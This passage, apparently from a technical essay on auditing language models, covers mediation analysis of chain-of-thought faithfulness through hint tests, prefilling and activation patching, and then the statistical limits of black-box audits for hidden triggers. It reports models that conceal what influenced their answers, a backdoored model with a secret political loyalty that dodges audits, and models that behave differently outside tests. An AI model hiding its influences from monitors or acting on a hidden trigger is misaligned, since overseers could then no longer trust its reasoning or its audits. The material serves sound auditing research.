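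The code also stays the same for runs that always support the option, but the auditor can't tell them apart from those that support it only with the hint. Across both types, 5% of all runs support the option and then choose something else. The "always" type contributes 0.15 if all of those runs belong to it and 0.20 if none do.

The data do not limit the contribution of the middle type, the runs whose reasoning would change from supporting to not supporting, because the auditor has never seen what these runs would choose with the hint and non-supporting reasoning.

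Adding the contributions puts *m* between 0.20 and 0.65, so the effect through the reasoning is between −0.05 and 0.40. The direct effect is between 0 and 0.45.

The range includes zero because every run in the middle row might have chosen the same option with its unhinted reasoning. More transcripts would not rule this out. If the hint can also reduce support, the range widens to −0.25 to 0.60, according to the formula that Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto give in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (2013). They derived it from Arvid Sjölander's 2009 bounds on direct effects and found that ranges of this kind always contain zero.

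The assumption about support may not hold, because a model might notice a hint and argue against it. An auditor can partly check this by asking each question repeatedly, with and without the hint. If the hint lowers the rate of support on any question, the assumption is false.

#### What a code leaves out

The table also assumes that the code captures everything in the reasoning that matters for the answer. Two texts could both be coded as supporting option B even though one only mildly favours it and the other insists on it. If the hint turns mild support into strong support, the code stays the same but the answer may change. The observed answers would then no longer limit the first and third rows of the table, and the range could be as wide as with hidden reasoning. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that reducing a continuous mediator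 to two values can make bounds invalid.

The coding may also contain errors. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether reasoning mentioned a hint. Its judgments matched their labels 80% of the time, but it identified only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint.

An auditor who uses the complete text instead of a code would need to find hinted runs that happened to produce exactly the same reasoning as unhinted ones. If the chance of matching each successive token were 90%, the chance of matching all 500 tokens of a passage would be about 1 in 10²³. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues, 2025) lists the general requirement that every relevant value of the mediator can occur under both conditions, which is called positivity or overlap. Long reasoning almost never meets this requirement in a finite sample, though reasoning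 limited to one of a few short phrases might.

Another approach is to ask how strong an uncoded factor would have to be to explain the result. *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) derives conditions of this kind for hidden factors that affect both the mediator and the outcome. In the hint example, the plausibility of the hinted option could be such a factor, since a plausible option is easier both to argue for and to choose.

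### When the auditor can write the reasoning

With prefilling, the auditor can observe the mixed rate:

1. Send a question without the hint and save the full reasoning.
2. Send the same question with the hint, insert the saved reasoning in place of the model's own, and let the model answer.
3. Repeat over many questions and count how often the model chooses the hinted option.

Suppose it does so 35% of the time. The effect through the reasoning is then 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, and the direct effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. The auditor now has single numbers, subject only to sampling error. With 1,000 independent runs per version, the margin of error on the 0.25 would be about four percentage points. The largest commercial providers do not let developers edit their current models' reasoning, so this experiment usually requires an open-weight model or special access.

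Imai and colleagues call the corresponding experiment on people a crossover design. The experimenter puts each subject in one condition and records the mediator, then puts the same subject in the other condition with the mediator held at its recorded value. To study hiring, they suggest sending employers real résumés from Black applicants, then sending the same résumés under white-sounding names. This holds qualifications at the level those applicants have, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the qualifications themselves.

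The design depends on two assumptions. One, no carry-over, is that the first condition doesn't affect the response in the second. Carry-over is a serious problem with people, who remember the first condition, but much less of one with independent requests to a model. The other, consistency, is that subjects respond to an assigned value of the mediator as they would if it had arisen naturally. Here, the model must respond to inserted reasoning as it would if it had just written the same reasoning itself.

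An auditor can partly check consistency by copying hinted reasoning back into the hinted prompt that produced it. The model should still choose the hinted option about 60% of the time. If the rate fell to 45%, the insertion itself would be changing the answers, perhaps because the interface puts the copied text in a different part of the model's output.

### Why prefilling gives a single number

In most mediation studies, hidden factors can affect both the mediator and the outcome. Sicker patients may take more aspirin and recover more slowly, which makes aspirin look harmful. An auditor who compares runs by the reasoning they contain faces a similar problem if the questions differ in ways the comparison ignores.

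This problem does not arise for a language model once the whole context is fixed. The probabilities for each next token depend only on the prompt and the text so far, and the sampler uses fresh random numbers for every draw. The random numbers used to generate the reasoning therefore affect the answer only through the tokens they produced. So for a given prompt and reasoning passage, the chance of each answer is the same whether the model wrote the passage or the auditor inserted it.

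For a single question, this gives

E[Y(1, R(0))] = Σ P(model writes *r* without the hint) × P(model chooses the hinted option, given the hint and *r*)

where the sum covers every possible reasoning text *r*. Step 1 of the experiment samples from the first probability and step 2 from the second, so the average result is the mixed rate. The auditor never needs to find the same text twice.

Pearl derived the general version of this formula for causal models whose hidden influences on each variable are independent. The formula's key condition is called cross-world independence because it links the outcome in one hypothetical world to the mediator in another. Breum and colleagues note that critics object that no experiment can verify this condition. But for a language model, an engineer could confirm it by reading the sampling code.

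Breum and colleagues' reanalysis of a peanut allergy trial shows how much a medical estimate can depend on such assumptions. Among 530 infants, avoiding peanuts raised the risk of allergy by 11.8 percentage points compared with eating them. The reanalysis estimated how much of this effect did not pass through a blood marker of the immune response. With all the usual assumptions, the estimate was 6.6 points. Dropping only cross-world independence gave a range from just below zero to about 25 points, and assuming only randomisation gave a range from −32 to 41 points.

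The argument for language models fails if something in the context varies without the auditor's knowledge. Suppose a provider secretly splits traffic between two models, one that argues for and chooses hinted options, and another that ignores hints. The auditor would often copy reasoning from the first model into the second, and the result would describe neither model. The same problem arises if the provider adds hidden instructions to some requests.

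Independent token noise would also make coded transcripts sufficient if the code captured everything relevant in the text. If every question had the rates in the example, Pearl's formula would give a mixed rate of

0.20 × (0.55 / 0.60) + 0.80 × (0.05 / 0.40) ≈ 0.28

and an effect through the reasoning of about 0.32. The prefilling experiment found 0.25, so the code must have missed something. One possible explanation is that non-supporting reasoning written with the hint has often considered and rejected it. Non-supporting reasoning written without the hint has never considered it, and may leave the model easier to sway.

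### Running all four combinations

Prefilling also allows the reverse experiment, which adds hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt. Suppose the model then chooses the hinted option 50% of the time.

| Prompt when answering | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With the hint | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The effect through the reasoning is 0.25 in the bottom row and 0.30 in the top row. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the hint and the reasoning interact. Each makes less difference when the other already favours the hinted option.

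Published studies often use the top row. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, an early application of mediation analysis to language models, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) kept the original question and substituted reasoning written for an altered one. For example, they changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune instead. Zaman and Srivastava likewise keep the prompt unhinted when they measure the indirect effect. Their direct effect compares the two figures in the left-hand column, so with the table's figures the two effects would be 0.30 and 0.15, which add up to 0.45 instead of 0.40. An auditor who reports the share of an effect that passes through the reasoning needs to state which prompt stayed fixed.

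James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed defining direct and indirect effects without combining two hypothetical worlds. They treat the exposure as having two components, one that acts on the mediator and one that acts on the outcome. A four-arm trial could then set the components separately. Breum and colleagues found that, with a single mediator and hidden confounding, the bounds on these "separable" effects are identical to Sjölander's. In medicine, splitting a treatment this way may require a drug that doesn't exist, but with a language model we can use different prompts for reasoning and answering, so the table above is already a four-arm trial.

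### When the interface shows only a summary

An auditor who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning cannot copy the reasoning itself, even if the interface accepts inserted text. Inserting the summary would measure only the summary's effect. The auditor could code the summary instead, but this would again give only bounds, and the codes could be wrong if the summary leaves something out.

An auditor in this position could insert standard passages, one supporting the hinted option and one not. Imai and colleagues call this a parallel design, in which one experiment randomises only the treatment and a second randomises both the treatment and the mediator. Suppose that, with the hint in the prompt, the model chooses the hinted option 90% of the time after the supporting passage and 20% of the time after the other.

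The auditor knows from coded summaries that unhinted reasoning supports the option in 20% of runs. By the Fréchet formula, in 10% to 20% of all runs, the unhinted reasoning supports the option and the model would choose it after the supporting passage. In 0% to 20% of all runs, the unhinted reasoning doesn't support the option but the model would choose it after the other passage. The mixed rate is the sum of these two shares, so it is between 10% and 40%.

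| What the auditor can do | Effect through the reasoning | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| See answers only | −0.40 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.80 |
| Code the reasoning | −0.25 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.65 |
| Code the reasoning, assuming the hint never reduces support | −0.05 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.45 |
| Code the reasoning and insert standard passages | 0.20 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.20 |
| Copy the model's own reasoning between prompts | 0.25 | 0.15 |

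With the standard passages, we can establish that the effect through the reasoning is positive, without assuming that the hint never reduces support. All three middle rows still depend on an accurate code that captures everything relevant. Each standard passage must therefore affect the model in the same way as any reasoning with the same code.

In a simulation based on a study of news stories and attitudes to immigration, Imai and colleagues found a similar improvement. The true indirect effect was 0.30. Randomising only the treatment gave bounds of −0.18 to 0.83, and adding the second experiment narrowed them to 0.09 to 0.69.

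Multiplying the hint's average effect on the reasoning by the reasoning's average effect on the answer doesn't always give the hint's effect through the reasoning. Imai and colleagues warn that this calculation can fail when the effects vary between subjects. Suppose that on half the questions, the hint makes the reasoning support option B, but the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. On the other half, the model always follows its reasoning, but the hint doesn't change it. Both average effects are 0.50, so their product is 0.25, but the true effect is zero because the hint never affects an answer through the reasoning.

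### Internal states and unnatural text

Prefilling fixes the words of the reasoning but not the model's internal states. The activations the model computes at each token of the copied reasoning can also depend on the prompt. If the prompt contains the hint, those activations can carry information about the hint to the answer, even if the copied words never mention it. The direct effect measured in the experiment includes this route.

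In an extreme case, a model might write the same row of dots with or without the hint and use the extra tokens to work out its answer. The hint's effect through the reasoning would be zero, although the model might answer differently without those tokens. This classification makes sense for someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because the dots reveal nothing about the hidden computation, but not for someone who wants to know whether the reasoning stage matters at all.

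Separating the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of the model's internal states requires white-box access. Jia and colleagues block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, which removes the most direct path between them. But if the reasoning tokens can still attend to the prompt, their activations can carry information from it to the answer. An auditor would also have to block or replace those activations.

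Prefilling can also create text that the model would never have written. If the model always comments on a hint when it sees one, it would never write its unhinted reasoning after a hinted prompt. The measured mixed rate is still correct by definition, but it describes a situation that never occurs in normal use. The mismatch can be greater in the reverse experiment, where the reasoning may discuss a professor whom the prompt doesn't mention.

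Reasoning from another source is further from normal use. For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues inserted reasoning written by GPT-4 and reported a "controlled" indirect effect instead of a natural one. Such a test can show that a model responds to good reasoning supplied to it, but the model's answers may depend much less on the reasoning it writes itself.

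## What experiments on reasoning text have found

Researchers have mostly studied stated reasoning in open-weight models, because they can read and rewrite the text those models produce before answering. Few experiments directly measure the effect that passes through the reasoning, and most use one of four simpler tests.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the result estimates | Access needed |
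|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | The prompt | How often the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | Readable reasoning |
| Truncation or corruption | All or much of the reasoning | How often the answer changes when damaged text replaces the original | Editable reasoning |
| Step edit | One step of the reasoning | How often the answer depends on that step's wording | Editable reasoning |
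| Activation patching | The model's internal values at chosen words, but not the words | How often the answer depends on the information stored there | White-box access |

### How often models acknowledge a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised hint tests in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned these features, even when the features changed the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints only 39% of the time.

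Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata, or black squares marking one option. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, then had another model, gpt-oss-20b, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For every model, dataset and hint, about 80% or more of these cases counted as unfaithful. With two larger models, the figure fell as low as 65%.

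The error rates Zaman and Srivastava give for 100 hand-labelled cases imply that the judge model missed 11 of the 16 real acknowledgements, and that only 5 of the 14 it reported (36%) were real. It therefore counted 86 unfaithful cases when the true number was 84. The total was nearly right because the 9 false acknowledgements almost offset the 11 missed ones. But 11 of the 86 cases were mislabelled, which could distort any further test run only on cases labelled unfaithful.

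The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. On one dataset, Qwen-3-32B followed the professor's hint in 84 cases. The judge labelled 55 of them unfaithful, even though every one of the model's reasoning texts on that dataset contained words related to the hint.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases, in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer:

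- Searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%.
- Sending the cases without a match to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%.
- Asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint served as a reason for the answer gave 69.7%.

The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The search and panel together found acknowledgements in 97.3% of those cases, and Claude found them in 53.9%. Claude rejected 883 cases that the other method accepted, while the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one method and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under one and 74.8% under the other, both far above Chen's 39%, although the prompts and model versions also differed.

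Young recommends reporting the range across several scoring methods. This range is useful, but its ends are not statistical bounds, because another reasonable scoring method could give a figure outside it.

### Reasoning that omits the hint

A model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning and still rely on that reasoning. To check for this, Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on the cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful.

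The first test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had made a difference. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 58 of 95 cases for Llama-3.2-3B with black-square hints on one dataset. With metadata hints, however, Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer in only 1 of 471 cases on another dataset.

They also trained models to forget one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether the answer changed when the model answered without reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in half or more of the usable cases in every setting. Gemma-3-4B tended to do better on the three-dots test and worse on this one, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

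The judge had missed some acknowledgements, so a few of these cases might not have belonged in the sample. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated both tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint. The rates fell slightly in a few settings, but the pattern stayed the same.

Mediation analysis gave more direct evidence. Researchers took reasoning written in response to a prompt with the professor's hint and inserted it into a prompt without the hint, again using only reasoning that did not mention the hint. This significantly raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata hints, and the effect through the reasoning was usually larger for black squares. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

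A hint can affect a model's answer through its reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. The omission is a problem for anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning, whether or not the hint acted through that reasoning, because they can't tell from the text what influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that such omissions are often just incomplete explanations. When they sampled Gemma-3-4B repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged the professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the chance would be 89% even if each response independently had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint. A user who reads one response would still usually see no acknowledgement.

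### Deleting and replacing steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the models' answers changed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones.

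Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used APIs to apply a similar test to 16 models, including closed models. They asked each model to reason step by step in its reply, deleted one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4. The paper calls reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative".

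However, the test pastes the remaining sentences into a new prompt along with the review, rather than editing the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.4 can classify the review by reading it again, so the result may show only that the task is easy. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their causal interpretation requires the model to treat the pasted text as a genuine reasoning trace.

Redundant steps could also explain a low score. If either of two sentences is sufficient for the answer, deleting one never changes it. Basu and Chakraborty argue that a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, which they consider implausible, but two would be enough.

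Small coding decisions can affect results as much as the choice of model. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected the software that extracted answers from replies about news topics, the share of reasoning steps that appeared necessary for Claude Opus's answers fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner test. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) prefilled the reasoning of twelve such models with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, then let them continue. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in fields such as mathematics, code and law. By the paper's definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful.

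For that figure, a model's reasoning counted as faithful only if it was consistent with the answer both with and without the inserted argument, and the insertion changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, so the figure doesn't mean the models ignored their reasoning half the time. For example, a model counted as unfaithful if it dropped the flawed argument and gave the right answer without saying what was wrong with the argument. Many users would prefer that to a model that followed the argument to a wrong answer.

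The two studies suggest different effects of reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty found that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, depended most on individual steps. Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families and found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the faithfulness score, from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. Both results could be right, because a model might depend on each step of a sound argument yet respond inconsistently to a flawed one. Han and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, since the versions within each family share roughly the same architecture and initial training.

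### Text edits and activation patches

Editing a reasoning step might change the answer simply because the model rereads the altered text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with activation patches on the same items to see how much this matters.

Their problems required a model to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names, writing down the name it reached at each step. For every step, they prepared an altered version of the problem in which that step led to a different name, and so to a different, known final answer. They then ran two experiments on the original problem:

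1. In the text edit, they replaced the name in the model's written step with the new one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.
2. In the activation patch, they left the written name alone. They ran the altered problem, saved the activations at the words where the model stated the new name, and substituted them at the matching words in the original run.

For both text edits and patches, the success rate is the share of cases in which the final answer changed to the one predicted. For Qwen3-4B, text edits succeeded 88.2% of the time and patches 76.9%. On matched items, the gap was 11.4 percentage points. It was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two-step chains, and narrowed to 6.6 points for six-step chains. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.6% with text edits and 54.8% with patches. Its patching score fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains,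 while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that evaluators should treat scores from text edits as upper bounds on how much a model uses its reasoning. Their averages fit that rule, but there are several reasons not to apply it generally.

The rule fails for some individual items. In 14 of about 850 comparisons, the patch changed the answer as predicted but the text edit did not. The reverse happened in 111.

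The patching score is also an imperfect measure of what the model uses. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt should have been enough to change the answer, but it succeeded only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may come from patches that failed to transfer the information. The score also depends on which layer the researchers patched, and the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. Putting the same activations at random positions produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, so some successes may have little to do with the step itself.

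Text edits can also make a model seem less dependent on its written steps than it is. A model that relies on those steps but checks them against the prompt might correct the altered name and give its original answer. The edit would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model had used the original step to reach it. Small models seem to make such corrections rarely when following chains of invented names, but more capable models might make them often on ordinary problems. The corrections in the benchmark by Han and colleagues suggest that this is a real possibility.

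The two tests also measure different things. An auditor can use the text-edit result directly to tell whether different wording in the reasoning would have changed the answer, but needs patching to find where the model stores the information it uses.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models descriptions of moral conflicts and suggested that each description's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from the DeepSeek model.

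The researchers then held each response fixed and compared the model's token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. Patching showed that a substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through activations at the words of the question and at "filler" tokens in the response, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Reading the response would not reveal this influence, and a prefilling experiment would count it as part of the direct effect.

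In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) proved that if two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in a test, no method based on those responses can tell them apart. This general limit on identification is close to true by definition. They also found that over 80% of the instability in automated verdicts on reasoning came from random variation between runs, which averaging can reduce.

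### Keeping only correct answers

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format. That left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the smaller model's scores cover fewer than half of the problems.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of selection can matter. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, then a second version of each problem with one intermediate value changed. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original problem, and let A be 1 if it correctly answered the changed version; each is 0 otherwise. Their measure of faithfulness is the average of A.

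For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the results for 1,000 problems were:

| | Solved the changed problem | Failed the changed problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the original | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Failed the original | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Over all problems, the faithfulness score is 507 / 1,000 = 50.7%. If an evaluator keeps only the problems the model originally solved, the score is 299 / 515 = 58.1%, which is 7.4 points higher (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4).

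A short formula gives the gap for any pair of yes-or-no results:

P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

To derive it, write the first term as P(A = 1 and C = 1) / P(C = 1) and put both terms over the same denominator. The numerator becomes

P(A = 1 and C = 1) − P(A = 1) × P(C = 1)

which is the covariance of A and C, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Here it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 ≈ 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074.

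The formula needs no assumptions about how the model works. Selection makes no difference if the two results are uncorrelated or if the model solves every original problem. If the results were negatively correlated, selection would lower the score.

Three other models that sometimes failed the original problems had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero. Difficulty explains part of the pattern, since an easy problem tends to be easy in both versions. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of editable operations accounted for about 43% of the gap.

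An evaluator who has results only for the originally solved problems can still bound the overall score, as with refused queries. Pan and Pan don't make this calculation, but it follows from their table. The model passed 299 of the 515 observed cases and could have passed anywhere from none to all of the other 485, so the overall score is between 29.9% and 78.4%. Pan and Pan recommend running the changed version of every problem, which removes that uncertainty.

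The score may not measure faithfulness, because the experiment changes the problem in the prompt, not the reasoning the model wrote, and sends each version as a separate request. A model could pass by solving both problems internally and ignoring its stated reasoning. The selection formula is still correct and applies equally to tests that edit the reasoning.

### What carries over to closed models

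The test by Pan and Pan needs only prompts and answers, so an auditor can run it on a closed model. Tests of the reasoning itself are harder to apply to closed models.

Hint tests work through an API if it returns the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), the study that produced Young's data, obtained the reasoning of all 12 open-weight models this way. For current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the auditor would have to score a summary instead. If 20% of the summaries acknowledge the hint, and the summariser may omit acknowledgements but never adds them, the rate in the raw reasoning could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

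Researchers have tried to insert reasoning into closed models by putting it in the prompt. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had to insist strongly that models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, start thinking from an incorrect passage. Han and colleagues tried to simulate insertion over several turns of conversation, but the models often treated the passage as something the user had written. Such experiments identify the effect of a user's suggestion, which may be much larger or smaller than the effect of the same words in the model's own reasoning.

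Wei and colleagues call their method "black-box", but it requires grey-box access under the definitions used here. The method removes parts of a reasoning text one at a time and measures how the probability of each later part changes. It doesn't need activations, but the auditor must be able to edit the reasoning and obtain the model's probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. The researchers tested only open-weight models.

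Existing results give auditors little reason to assume that a closed model behaves like open-weight ones. In the benchmark by Han and colleagues, faithfulness scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Scores also varied within the Qwen3 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 42%. Mohammad and colleagues tested automated detectors of unfaithful reasoning on models the detectors had not been trained on. Detectors trained on open-weight models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on models behind an API, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

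## Hidden triggers

In a hint test, the researchers write the hint, so they know which words to add to the prompt. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger usually doesn't know what to add. The trigger could be a phrase, a date, a writing style or a combination of topics.

An audit report could make three claims about triggers, and each needs different evidence:

- Adding a particular phrase makes the model misbehave.
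- At least one trigger exists, whatever it may be.
- Triggers will cause a certain amount of harm when people use the model.

### Testing a suspected trigger

An auditor who suspects that a phrase is a trigger can test it as they would a name, by sending the same prompts with and without it. This point-identifies the phrase's average effect.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied three sizes of a Qwen model that they had given a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encourage extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but only if the user has expressed certain views. In 200 conversations that met this condition, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour 69.5% of the time. In 200 similar conversations that didn't, it showed the behaviour 1.5% of the time. The difference is 68 percentage points, with a margin of error of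 about seven, so 400 conversations are plenty to detect the trigger's effect for someone who already knows the trigger.

Bad outputs from a suspect model need to be compared with outputs from a version without the hidden behavior. When an automated auditor knew both the politician the model secretly favored and the condition that triggered this loyalty, it got loyal-looking replies from the smallest model in 40% of 20 audits. It got them from the original version of that model, which had no hidden loyalty, in 70%.

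Trying many phrases and reporting the worst one can also make chance variation look like a trigger. CrowdStrike's Tibet figure of 27.2%, against a baseline of 19%, came from one of 121 configurations. If none of the configurations had any effect and each produced 250 independent replies, the highest of the 121 rates would still average between 25% and 26%. The real chance variation was probably smaller, because replies to the same coding tasks are not independent, so this calculation doesn't show that the result was a fluke. But an auditor who finds a suspicious phrase this way should test it again with fresh queries.

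### Whether any trigger exists

An auditor can prove that a trigger exists by finding one phrase that still works when retested, but can rule triggers out only by trying every candidate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger may be much longer.

We can also state this as a bound on the largest effect of any trigger. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time without a trigger, the largest effect could be as much as 99 percentage points. Testing candidate triggers can raise the lower bound, but the upper bound stays at 99 points until the auditor has tested every candidate.

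Even with a complete list of possible triggers, the number of queries an auditor needs depends on what the auditor can learn from failed attempts. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) studied an auditor who has a list of possible backdoored classifiers, each with its own trigger, and must find the trigger that works on the classifier being audited. They constructed two families of classifiers in which the triggers work equally well and each query returns each label equally often overall. With 48 possible classifiers, the best strategy needs at most 5 queries in one family and 15 in the other, because the labels that unsuccessful triggers produce rule out many classifiers at once in the first family but hardly any in the second. If the auditor learns only whether a trigger worked, both families require 47 queries. Hwang and Seok confirmed the query counts of 5 and 15 on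 image classifiers they trained.

A language model that gives a perfectly normal reply to every wrong phrase is like the 47-query case, but with a vastly longer list.

Hwang and Seok also give a formula for an auditor who draws candidates at random and accepts any trigger that works well enough. Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidates works, and every candidate's success rate is at least 20 percentage points above or below the auditor's threshold. Testing 3,689 candidates 158 times each (about 583,000 queries) is then enough to find a working trigger with 95% probability. An auditor who doesn't know what share of candidates work can't calculate when to stop.

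### What 10,000 clean replies establish

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from the audit distribution and gets no bad outputs. If the true rate of bad outputs were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate under the audit distribution is below 0.03%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of queries.

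This limit assumes that the auditor recognises every bad output. If the auditor's check catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. Refusals can raise it more. If a safety classifier declined 100 of the 10,000 prompts, and the claim is about how the model would behave without the classifier, all 100 might have produced bad outputs, and the limit would be about 1.2%.

The result also bounds only the rate of bad outputs and can't rule out a trigger. Suppose a phrase always produces a bad output but appears in only 1 in 100,000 audit prompts. An audit of 10,000 queries would have a 90% chance of missing it. The same phrase could appear in a tenth of real users' prompts, so the audit alone doesn't bound the rate of bad outputs in deployment.

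### Extending the limit to deployment

An auditor can extend the limit to deployment by capping how much more common any input is there than in the audit. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that input *x* produces a bad output. If no input is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in the audit, then

deployment rate = Σ P_deployment(*x*) × *b*(*x*) ≤ 20 × Σ P_audit(*x*) × *b*(*x*) = 20 × audit rate

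The deployment rate is therefore below 20 × 0.03% = 0.6%. This example applies a general inequality to a language model audit, using illustrative numbers.

An auditor can get such a cap by drawing 5% of the audit prompts at random from those that users send. Every input is then at least one-twentieth as common in the audit as in deployment, so the cap is 20 whatever the trigger is. However, the auditor could get the same guarantee from the 500 real prompts alone, because no bad outputs in 500 queries also gives a limit of 0.6%. The other 9,500 queries might reveal a trigger, but they don't strengthen the guarantee.

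A restricted interface can also provide a cap. Suppose a lender's tool accepts only a million combinations of answers, and the auditor picks each with equal probability. If no combination makes up more than 1 in 50,000 real applications, the cap is again 20.

Matching audit prompts to real prompts by broad category isn't enough. Legal questions might make up 10% of both, but a trigger phrase within those questions could still be thousands of times more common in real use.

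Black-box access doesn't reveal what real users send, so the auditor needs the provider's logs or a reliable guarantee about the interface. The cap on the bad-output rate also holds only as long as usage stays the same, and someone who knows a trigger can wait until the audit is over to use it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a correction for a sample that only approximately matches real traffic. If no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between the two, the cap rises by at most one point, here from 0.6% to 1.6%.

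### The minimum error of a random audit

Srivastava's main results show how wrong an auditor can be when nothing links the audit to deployment. The trigger can arise without malice, as in one of the paper's examples, where a company tests a self-driving car almost entirely in good weather and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. The same analysis applies to a model that detects tests and behaves differently outside them.

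The first result is for an auditor who draws queries at random from a fixed audit distribution. It uses four quantities:

- *m* is the number of queries.
- ε is the largest share of audit inputs that contain the trigger.
- δ is the smallest share of real inputs that contain it.
- *L* is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof compares two models:

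1. One model is safe. The other has a trigger, but behaves exactly like the safe model on every input without it.
2. The average harm in deployment differs between the two models by at least δ*L*.
3. The chance that none of the *m* audit queries contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)^*m*. When that happens, the two models give the auditor the same evidence.
4. The auditor must then make the same estimate for both models, and any single estimate is wrong by at least half of δ*L* for one of them.

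Srivastava concludes that, for at least one of the two models, the auditor's expected error is at least

(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

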